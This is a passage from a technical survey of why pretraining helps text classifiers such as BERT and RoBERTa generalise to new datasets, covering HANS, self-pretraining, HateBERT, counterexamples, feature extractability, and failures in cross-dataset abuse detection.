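| BERT Base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining added 16.6 points on MNLI and 12.6 on HANS, where BERT with random weights did no better than guessing. Since the network and the labelled data were the same, the transformer design can't explain these gains. Without pretraining, BERT scored about ten points lower on MNLI than ESIM, an older LSTM-based model. The ESIM scores come from earlier papers. A transformer trained only on labelled data can therefore do worse than the models BERT replaced.

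Pretraining gave no gain on PAWS. BERT Base scored 4.5 points lower with pretraining than without it, and no model reached 50%. The PAWS test has only 677 pairs, but that is enough to rule out an improvement as large as the one on HANS. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because pretraining helps only when that data contains enough examples that contradict the shortcut.

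Pretraining made the gain on HANS possible, but most of it also depended on unusually long fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues made up to 20 passes through the training data, and accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, long after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. An earlier BERT model with the usual short fine-tuning had scored only 53.8% on HANS.

HANS and PAWS are also unusual targets because they were designed to defeat one shortcut. Tu and colleagues did not test random-weight BERT on an ordinary pair of datasets such as SST-2 and IMDb. That experiment would show how much pretraining reduces the kind of drop that most users face.

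### Ten times as much text

RoBERTa has BERT's design but about ten times as much pretraining text. In Tu and colleagues' results, RoBERTa Base beat BERT Base by 2.9 points on MNLI and 11.6 on HANS.

RoBERTa's lead over BERT Large also grew on some more ordinary targets. In the film-review tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, it averaged 1.7 points on the source datasets and about 3.5 on the targets. On the larger GLUE-X benchmark, it averaged 4.5 points on the source datasets and 5.8 on the targets. But the lead hardly changed when Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned both models on MNLI's telephone conversations. It was 5.6 points on telephone conversations, 4.9 on letters and 6.2 on face-to-face conversations.

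These results measure cross-dataset performance directly, but they can't show that the extra text was the cause, because RoBERTa's developers changed the training procedure as well as the text. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that the amount of data is one of the largest differences between the two models.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. BERT Large has about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, but its average drop was slightly bigger in film reviews and three points bigger in sentence similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger ALBERT models did not have smaller drops, and they contrast this with computer vision, where larger models do. A larger model can still score higher on the target dataset. BERT Large beat BERT Base by about a point on new film reviews and by nearly nine points on HANS.

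They also warn that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. On reading comprehension questions, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But on the restaurant reviews in the same paper, DistilBERT's average score rose slightly when the cuisine changed, and its 91.6% average on new cuisines was higher than that of both BERT Base (90.5%) and BERT Large (90.9%).

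### Why the amount of text is not enough

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that pretrained transformers are more robust partly because their pretraining data is large and diverse. But they also point out that BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens, while the GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion. If the amount of text were decisive, the GloVe-based models should have transferred better.

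BERT went over its text about 40 times, for a total of some 128 billion tokens, but that is still less than a sixth of GloVe's total. Broader data doesn't explain BERT's advantage either, because GloVe's text came from a crawl of the web, which covers far more than the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on.

It also matters how much of the information in the pretraining text reaches the classifier. GloVe supplies only word vectors, whereas BERT's pretraining also sets the weights that combine words. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the training method may help, since image models that learn from unlabelled data through a similar task are also more robust. If two models learn in the same way, the one trained on more or broader text could still have an advantage.

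In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the pretraining text. They started with a model much like BERT and changed it step by step, training ten versions for a million steps each. Replacing Wikipedia and books with RefinedWeb, a much larger and more varied collection of web pages, raised the average GLUE score by 3.6%, the biggest gain from any change, followed by 2.9% from doubling the model's size. Since the number of training steps stayed the same, the gain from RefinedWeb came from newer and more varied text rather than longer training.

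The factors ranked differently in a smaller experiment. *Cramming* (2022) describes training a BERT-like model in one day on a single graphics processor. Changes to the architecture added about two points on GLUE, changes to the data about one, and changes to the training procedure about half a point. The model may not have had time to use a larger collection of text.

Extra text also seems to help less once there is already a lot. Antoun and colleagues trained a second ModernBERT on a filtered French collection with about three times as much distinct text. It learned faster, but its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on inference and fell slightly on reviews. They suggest the benchmarks may be too easy to show an improvement. If so, a test on a new dataset might still reveal one, but neither this study nor the two on GLUE included such a test.

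Separating the quantity of pretraining data from its variety is harder still, and the clearest attempts used images. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) cut the number of image categories in the pretraining data to a quarter and used four times as many images of each, keeping the total the same. The robustness of the fine-tuned models did not change. They concluded that quantity was the main influence on robustness and that variety had little effect.

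By contrast, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that effective robustness increased with the size, diversity and difficulty of the data, although it disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. The closest evidence for text comes from Liu, Kumar and colleagues, who found that more pretraining text improved average effective robustness in two of three tasks. However, they didn't vary the breadth of the text separately from its amount.

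### Pretraining on the task's own text

If broad text were essential, pretraining on a narrow dataset should help little. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. For each of ten datasets, they removed the labels, pretrained a network from random weights on the text, and then fine-tuned it on the same text with the labels restored. They call this self-pretraining. Most of the experiments used a small version of ELECTRA, a transformer pretrained to detect replaced words.

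They measured how much of the usual benefit remained:

benefit = (self-pretrained score − random-weight score) / (standard pretrained score − random-weight score)

On AG News, for example, the three scores were 94.34, 91.75 and 93.72, so the benefit was 2.59 / 1.97, or 131%. The average over the ten datasets was 104%, and self-pretraining beat standard pretraining on seven of them. The table shows five of the datasets, along with a control that pretrained on a sample of Wikipedia no larger than the dataset:

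| | Random weights | Own text | Wikipedia sample | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| MNLI | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| PAWS | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

MNLI's training text is only 65MB, about 1/200 the size of the standard collection of books and Wikipedia, but pretraining on it gave 77% of the usual benefit. The Wikipedia samples gave about 85% on average. Much of pretraining's benefit therefore doesn't require a huge collection of text or text from the task. Results were similar for a larger model, RoBERTa Base, with self-pretraining ahead on five of the ten datasets.

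The percentages can exaggerate small differences. Standard pretraining improved AG News by only two points, so an extra 0.6 points counts as another 31% of the benefit. Self-pretraining fell further behind on tasks that require more than choosing a label for a text. On a question-answering dataset, the self-pretrained ELECTRA scored 63.0, compared with 76.0 for the standard version.

Krishna and colleagues also pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. In 88% of these combinations, the model got more than half the usual benefit of pretraining. The type of text seemed to matter more than the amount. Pretraining on 27MB of news gave an average GLUE score of 74.3, while 1.4GB of Amazon reviews gave 66.1 and starting from random weights gave 53.2.

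Every model learned from labels in the dataset on which it was tested, so these tests measure intra-dataset performance, although they resemble cross-dataset tests. The study shows that broad pretraining text is often unnecessary for good intra-dataset performance, but not whether a self-pretrained classifier would generalise to another dataset. Breadth could matter more in that case, since a model pretrained only on its source dataset has no information about words absent from it.

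There is also some evidence that the two kinds of pretraining produce different classifiers despite their similar scores. When a self-pretrained model and a standard model were compared on MNLI, exactly one of them was right on 14.8% of the examples. For two models with the same pretraining, the figure was between 6% and 7%. The standard model's higher accuracy explains part of this difference, but the same pattern appeared on datasets where the two were almost equally accurate.

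Other studies confirm that pretraining can help without any outside data. *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) reports that self-pretraining produced large gains on tasks with very long inputs and let simpler networks match more complex ones. Comparing designs trained from random weights can therefore be misleading, because some networks need pretraining to perform at their best. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) examines two possible reasons for such gains. Pretraining may help a network learn features of the data, or it may just provide better starting weights for later training.

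### Adding abusive text to BERT's pretraining

Researchers in abuse detection have tried following broad pretraining with further training on narrower text. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued BERT Base's fill-in-the-blank training on almost 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This changed the model's predictions markedly. For a sentence beginning "Women are", BERT's top suggestions included "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were insults.

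They then fine-tuned both models on OffensEval, HatEval and AbusEval, a third Twitter dataset that covers insults aimed at a person or group. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| AbusEval | AbusEval | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| HatEval | HatEval | 48.0 | 51.6 |
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 71.0 | 71.3 |
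| OffensEval | HatEval | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 |

HateBERT scored higher than BERT in all three intra-dataset tests, by an average of 2.7 points. It also scored higher in four of the six transfers between datasets, but it trailed by more in the other two, so its average over the six was 0.4 points lower than BERT's. Caselli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that HateBERT transfers better.

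Two of HateBERT's four wins came from transfers between OffensEval and AbusEval, which contain the same tweets labelled under different definitions of abuse, so those wins don't show that it generalises better to new tweets. In the four transfers where the tweets also changed, HateBERT scored 0.2 and 1.3 points higher than BERT in two and 2.9 and 3.5 points lower in the other two. After training on HatEval, HateBERT found 18% of OffensEval's offensive tweets, while BERT found 22%, and a smaller share of the tweets HateBERT flagged were offensive.

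Both models also did better on HatEval's test tweets after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval itself, which suggests that HatEval's training and test portions differ a good deal. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that more abusive text in pretraining makes a classifier transfer better. It also can't separate the effect of abusive language from that of informal online writing, because Caselli and colleagues did not continue training another copy of BERT on ordinary Reddit messages.

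## How could pretraining help a classifier on data it was not trained on?

Pretraining probably helps mainly by giving the classifier usable representations of words and phrases that the source dataset lacks, and by letting it learn more from the few source examples that contradict a spurious correlation. There is also some evidence, from artificial sentences, that extensive pretraining makes a model rely more on grammar and less on superficial cues. Another theory is that pretraining leads to solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights, but such sensitivity has proved a poor guide to performance on new data.

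### Words missing from the source dataset

Suppose unhappy reviewers in the source dataset call films "disgusting", while those in the target dataset call them "revolting", a word that never occurs in the source.

A bag-of-words classifier might give "disgusting" a weight of −2, where negative scores indicate an unfavourable review. But it has no weight for "revolting", so "The ending is revolting" scores 0, which favours neither label.

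A static embedding lets a classifier score words that were not in its labelled data. In a simplified embedding with two numbers per word instead of the usual few hundred, "disgusting" might be (0.9, 0.1) and "revolting" (0.8, 0.2). The values are similar because the two words appear in similar contexts in the pretraining text. Suppose the classifier learns from the source reviews to multiply the first number by −2 and ignore the second. It then scores "disgusting" at −1.8 and "revolting" at −1.6, even though no labelled review contained "revolting".

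But "revolting" can also mean "rebelling". "The peasants are revolting against the king" only describes the plot, yet the static vector for "revolting" is still (0.8, 0.2) and the word still scores −1.6. A contextual model computes the word's vector from the whole sentence, so it might produce (0.8, 0.2) when the word describes the ending and (0.0, 0.9) when it describes the peasants. The same classifier would then score the first −1.6 and the second 0. An LSTM on top of static vectors can also use the surrounding words, but it has to learn how from the labelled reviews, none of which contain "revolting".

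If this is how pretraining helps, BERT's lead over an SVM should grow with the share of words in the target dataset that are missing from the source dataset. Out-of-domain vocabulary was one of the stronger predictors in the study of 1,698 classifiers. BERT's lead over a network with GloVe vectors should depend more on ambiguous words and complicated sentences, since GloVe also covers words missing from the source.

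In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions within datasets. They trained the same kind of network on fixed vectors from BERT, fixed vectors from GloVe, and fixed random vectors, which contain no information about meaning. For six sentence-classification datasets and one dataset of names, they split the held-out examples into an easier and a harder half in three ways: by how ambiguous the words were, by how complex the text was, and by how rare the words were in the training data or how many were missing from it.

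BERT's lead over random vectors was larger on the harder half of the sentences in 19 of 21 comparisons. On the SST film reviews, for example, it was 8.7 points larger for the more ambiguous sentences and 2.3 points larger for those with more unseen words. BERT's lead over GloVe was also larger on the harder half in 11 of the 14 comparisons based on ambiguity and complexity, but it was about the same whether sentences had many unseen words or few.

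Exposure to more words during pretraining can help explain why BERT beats an SVM, but not why it beats an LSTM with GloVe vectors. Its advantage over the LSTM more likely comes from how BERT combines words.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

HANS is difficult for models trained on MNLI because MNLI rewards the shortcut of relying on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Tu and colleagues propose that pretraining helps a model learn from the rare MNLI examples in which this shortcut fails, which could explain BERT's gains on HANS. Words missing from the training data can't explain these gains, because HANS uses short, simple sentences, typically about people such as doctors, lawyers and managers.

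In 727 of MNLI's about 393,000 training pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. To find out how much such pairs mattered, Tu and colleagues took all the pairs in which the second sentence did not follow and ranked them by the share of its words that also appeared in the first. They removed increasing numbers of pairs from the top of this ranking, fine-tuned models on the rest and tested them on HANS. As a control, they removed the same numbers of pairs at random.

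Removing training pairs at random did not change accuracy on HANS, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it for all the models. After about 25,000 pairs (6.4% of the training data) were removed, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing and did no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa Large did slightly better. The removed pairs included many more than the 727 perfect counterexamples, so pairs with partial overlap probably also help models avoid the shortcut.

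Removing the counterexamples from the source dataset eliminated the pretrained model's advantage on HANS, even though it did not affect pretraining. This is evidence against the common idea that models like BERT can handle patterns missing from the source dataset because they saw so much varied text in pretraining. A model that could extrapolate in this way should still have done well on HANS after the removal.

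The results for the different parts of HANS support the same conclusion. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples resemble the HANS category in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. BERT Base scored 75.8% on that category, but 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest score was for pairs in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists".

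Pretraining may not have helped on PAWS, the paraphrase test with reordered words, because some patterns need more counterexamples than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

A small number of counterexamples affected the PAWS results. Fine-tuning BERT on the Quora questions together with several related datasets raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the 364,000 Quora pairs lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

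Counterexamples also help explain why longer fine-tuning improved the HANS results. Because they are rare, they contribute little to the average error that the training algorithm minimises. BERT's error on high-overlap counterexamples in the training data took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Its accuracy on held-out counterexamples of this kind levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with about the fifth for all examples. A developer who ends training when the overall score on the source dataset levels off may therefore do so before the model has finished learning from the counterexamples.

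Another approach is to train the model further on hard examples. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) first trained a simple bag-of-words model on MNLI. They selected the 63,390 pairs that it never classified correctly, or classified correctly and later got wrong. They then fine-tuned BERT on the whole dataset, and then on these pairs alone. The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%. A second round on the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%.

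Long fine-tuning may also matter less than it first appeared. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reached their 62.9% starting point after three passes through the data, while Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% with up to 20. Some of the difference between studies may be due to chance, since McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models varied widely on HANS.

If this explanation is right, a pretrained classifier should transfer best when its training data contains at least a few examples of the patterns that are common in the new dataset. In abuse detection, a few friendly uses of a slur labelled as benign might be enough for BERT to learn that the slur alone doesn't make a post abusive. If the annotators labelled every use as abusive, pretraining probably wouldn't correct the error.

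The removal experiment could also mean that a model can still recognise the difference in meaning but has not learned to use it, since the shortcut fits the remaining labels better once the counterexamples are taken out.

### Relying on grammar instead of surface cues

Fine-tuned models sometimes fail to use helpful information they contain. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that BERT's vectors show who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy. Yet BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI often fail on the HANS pairs in which subject and object are swapped.

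*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more pretraining makes models use grammatical information when a simpler cue would also work. In one of its tasks, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical feature) and contains the word "the" (the surface cue), while every sentence labelled 0 has neither. A model can therefore label the training data perfectly using either feature. The test sentences have only one of the two, so they show which one the model learned to use. A score of 1 means the model always used the grammatical feature, and −1 means it always used the surface cue.

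Each of the 20 tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or capital letters. The experimenters pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and books. They also tested the published RoBERTa Base, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words.

When only the grammatical rule fitted the labels, most models learned it, although two of the four features were difficult for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. When both rules fitted, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only RoBERTa Base followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly, and it still used the surface cue much of the time.

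The experimenters then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface cue. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
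| About 30 billion | Mixed results even at 0% |

In one task, RoBERTa Base needed only ten counterexamples among the 10,000 sentences.

These results support the idea that pretraining helps models learn from rare examples. But they also suggest that Tu and colleagues went too far in concluding that pretrained models don't extrapolate, since RoBERTa Base sometimes followed the general rule without any counterexamples. The rules here are much simpler than those needed for natural language inference, and Warstadt and colleagues expect harder ones to require more pretraining. RoBERTa Base was pretrained on text that was both larger in amount and more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

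Pretraining protected against some surface cues better than others. The models seldom relied on sentence length but relied heavily on capital letters. If all the abusive posts in a source dataset were longer than the rest and in capitals, BERT would be more likely to use the capitals as a shortcut than the length.

Lovering and colleagues offer a way to predict which feature a model will use. Their measure, minimum description length (MDL), reflects how easily a classifier can learn a feature from a pretrained model. They train a classifier on a small block of examples and use it to predict whether the next block has the feature, then add that block to the training data and repeat. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. A prediction of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits and a prediction of 0.5 costs one bit. A feature that the classifier learns quickly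 has a low total cost. The comparison between two features is

relative extractability = MDL(spurious feature) / MDL(general feature)

A value above 1 means that the general feature is easier to learn.

The measure was first tried on an LSTM with no pretraining, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the true rule was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the LSTM made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

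One study used 20 datasets of artificial English sentences that a model had to judge for grammar. It increased the share of counterexamples in each dataset from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect. The easier the general feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between ease of extraction and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for an LSTM with GloVe vectors. In some of the tasks where the general feature was the easier one to extract, T5 learned it without any counterexamples.

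The models also differed in whether they could learn the general feature when no spurious one competed with it. BERT and T5 learned it in all 20 tasks, but the GloVe-based LSTM learned it in only 11. This would help explain BERT's advantage on new data if the spurious feature no longer predicts the label there.

Lovering and colleagues did not show that making a feature easier to extract causes a model to use it, but the tendency to use easily extracted features may extend beyond ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies their measure to GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples, on sentiment and toxicity tasks.

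### Wider optima

Another explanation concerns the weights that training finds. Training looks for a setting of the network's weights where the error on the source dataset is at a low point, or optimum. An optimum is wide if small changes to the weights barely increase the error. A new dataset changes the error at every setting, so the lowest point moves. The trained weights may still have a low error after that shift if the optimum is wide, but the error may rise sharply if it is narrow.

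In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) compared BERT Large with the same network trained from random weights on four datasets. They plotted the error at

θ₀ + αδ₁ + βδ₂

where θ₀ is the starting weights, δ₁ is the change made by training on the dataset, and δ₂ is the change made by training on a different one. Varying α and β gives a map of the error around the solution. The pretrained network had much wider optima and a smoother path to them. It also reached them in fewer passes through the data, and 20 extra passes on a small paraphrase dataset barely changed its accuracy.

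But these maps show only two directions in a space with about 340 million dimensions, and Hao and colleagues tested each model only on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. Width is also hard to measure. In some networks, multiplying the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next by ten leaves every output the same but changes the apparent width.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured the width of optima in ways that correct for such rescaling, using image models and BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. Overall, width did not correlate well with performance on held-out data, and in several cases narrower optima were associated with fewer errors on data from a different distribution. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness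 To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that even in simple two-layer networks, the widest optima sometimes generalise badly. Pretraining may well lead to wider optima, but there is little reason to think this is why BERT does better on new datasets.

Another experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests a more plausible reason. After fine-tuning BERT Large, they reset eight of its 24 layers to their pretrained values and measured accuracy again:

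| | Fine-tuned | First eight layers reset | Middle eight reset | Last eight reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Resetting the first eight layers lowered performance by at most 2.2 points, while resetting the last eight lowered it by between 12 and 54. Much of what the fine-tuned classifier uses therefore comes directly from pretraining and isn't specific to the source dataset.

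### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning changes the features of examples from the fine-tuning dataset more than those of examples unlike them, so the two sets of features no longer match.

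In a simplified version of the film-review example, suppose that pretraining gives both "disgusting" and "revolting" the single number 1, which the classifier multiplies by a weight v. The right score for both words is −2, but only "disgusting" occurs in the source. If the developer freezes the word numbers and trains only v, training on "disgusting" moves v to −2, so "revolting" gets the right score too.

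Now suppose that training can change the word numbers too, and that v starts at 0. Both v and the number for "disgusting", b, change until v × b = −2. If training takes very small steps, b² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so v ends at about −1.25 and b at about 1.60. "Disgusting" scores −2 as before. The number for "revolting" is still 1, because the word never appeared in training, so it scores only −1.25. That is still negative, but a few mildly positive words could outweigh it.

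Training v first and then fine-tuning everything avoids the problem. When the second stage begins, v is already −2, so there is no error left to correct and the word numbers stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new data differ enough from the source, fine-tuning does worse on the new data than training only the last layer, no matter when it stops. They then tested the idea on ten shifts between image datasets. The average accuracies were:

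| Method | Source data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the last layer, then fine-tune all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten new datasets. The two exceptions were built to replicate the source dataset closely. On one, a replication of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and training only the last layer scored 82.7%. Even when stopped at the best point for the new data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the last layer.

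In the experiments, the features of source and new data changed by more similar amounts than in the word example. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of new images 89% as far as those of source images, whereas "revolting" did not move at all. BERT may behave more like the image models, because different words share most of its weights. All these experiments used images, so it remains uncertain how much fine-tuning harms BERT's performance on new text. If fine-tuning does harm it, BERT's usual cross-dataset scores understate how much pretraining could help.

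### Which explanations can hold together

Pretraining can help a classifier both by teaching it more words and by helping it learn from rare counterexamples. These help with different parts of a target dataset. A classifier might need a wider vocabulary to understand "revolting" and counterexamples to recognise a friendly use of a slur. According to the work on surface cues, a few counterexamples can be enough partly because pretraining makes the general feature easier to extract.

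Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, conclude that pretraining helps models extrapolate but doesn't correct biases in the training data. Tu and colleagues seem to disagree about extrapolation. They conclude that pretraining doesn't enable it but does reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Tu and colleagues disagree partly because they use "extrapolation" differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count moving to a different domain as extrapolation, as in the change from "disgusting" to "revolting", while Tu and colleagues use the word to mean handling a pattern that the training data doesn't contain. Both accounts imply that pretraining does little to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut if the source dataset has no counterexamples.

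When the training data contained a few examples that contradicted the bias, pretraining helped a good deal on HANS. This is more than Cohen-Wang and colleagues' conclusion suggests, although they offer it only as a rule of thumb. They also found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias can work much better than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset that has it. This is consistent with the gains from a second round of training on hard examples.

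The findings conflict more sharply on how long to fine-tune. Longer fine-tuning helped on HANS but eliminated effective robustness in the image experiments of Andreassen and colleagues, and the theory of distorted features also predicts harm. Each finding could be right for different targets. Long fine-tuning should help when the target needs a rule that a few source examples illustrate, as HANS does, and hurt when the target is full of unfamiliar words or topics. If a target dataset had both properties, no single stopping point would be best for all of it, and one could not tell from the source score alone which problem matters more.

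## When do pretrained classifiers still fail on a new dataset?

Pretrained classifiers still fail when the source and target datasets define a label differently, when the target contains topics or victims that the source barely covers, and when the two datasets have very different shares of positive examples. Training on several datasets at once can fill gaps in topic coverage, but one classifier can't match the labels of two sets of annotators who would label the same post differently.

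### Labels that mean different things

If the source dataset's annotators would disagree with the target's annotators on 20% of the target posts, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the source annotators' judgements would be 80% accurate on the target. Pretraining might bring an imperfect classifier closer to that limit, but a classifier could exceed it only by departing from the judgements it was trained to reproduce.

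*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets. Annotators had marked a Wikipedia comment as toxic if it was rude, hateful or otherwise likely to make someone leave the conversation. BERT's overall macro-F1 on the tweets was about 0.90, which looks like excellent transfer.

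The result varied widely by type of abuse and by topic. To identify topics, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found 20 topics in the Wikipedia comments, which they sorted by hand into general topics, topics linked to insults or identity groups, and topics specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and copyright. They then assigned each tweet to its closest topic. The table shows the percentage of tweets that BERT classified correctly:

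| | All tweets | General topics | Insults and identity | Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94 | 94 | 96 | 91 |
| Founta, hateful | 62 | 65 | 62 | 43 |
| Waseem, racist | 35 | 37 | 36 | 20 |
| Waseem, sexist | 26 | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| Founta, normal | 96 | 95 | 97 | 99 |

Founta's abusive and normal tweets make up 89% of the test set, so the overall score hardly reflects the failure on racism and sexism. Founta's definition of abuse, which covers strongly rude or hurtful language in general, is also the closest to Wikipedia's definition of toxicity.

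BERT easily detected explicit abuse, whatever its label. One of the 20 topics consisted almost entirely of swearing, and BERT caught at least 99% of the abusive, hateful, racist and sexist tweets in that topic. But it also flagged 74% of the topic's few normal tweets. It missed most of the racism and sexism that contained no swear words.

Some of those misses may be correct under Wikipedia's definition. The Waseem guidelines cover tweets that misrepresent a minority or criticise it unjustifiably, which a person can do politely. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also point out that the Wikipedia comments contain few examples of such abuse. They did not relabel the tweets under Wikipedia's definition, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure came from the definition rather than from missing examples. The pattern fits Fortuna and colleagues' finding that "toxic" and "abusive" work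 better as training categories than "hate speech".

Studies that use the same dataset, such as Davidson, can define its hate class differently. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) counts a Davidson tweet as hate if most annotators called it hateful, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hateful. The second group makes up 69.8% of the hate class, making the class 3.3 times as large as it would be under a simple majority rule. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, left out Davidson's offensive tweets, while Swamy and colleagues merged all of them with the hateful ones. Cross-dataset scores from these three studies are therefore not comparable.

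### Missing topics and target groups

Bourgeade and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on general hate speech detect hatred of particular groups. They fine-tuned five pretrained transformers on several Twitter datasets, keeping only hateful and normal tweets. These are RoBERTa's macro-F1 scores:

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
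| Davidson | 93.3 | – | 82.5 |
| Founta | 80.8 | 74.5 | – |
| AMI IberEval (misogyny) | 88.8 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| AMI EVALITA (misogyny) | 69.6 | 60.7 | 58.5 |
| Waseem (sexism) | 87.1 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Waseem (racism) | 86.3 | 56.9 | 75.5 |
| HatEval (women) | 56.9 | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| HatEval (immigrants) | 38.2 | 47.8 | 56.8 |

The two general datasets transferred fairly well to each other but poorly to the sexism and misogyny datasets. HatEval's tweets about immigrants are an exception, because RoBERTa did better on them after training on Founta than after training on HatEval itself. Bourgeade and colleagues also blame the mismatch between HatEval's training and test portions.

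Transferring between sexism and racism was even harder. RoBERTa scored 46.3 on Waseem's racist tweets after training on four datasets about women, and 44.0 on Waseem's sexist tweets after training on two datasets about race and immigration. Labelling every tweet normal would score about 46 and 44, so these models had learned almost nothing that applied to the other group. Different definitions are an unlikely cause, because the two halves of Waseem share their annotators and their normal tweets. Authorship may have contributed, since one user wrote most of the racist tweets.

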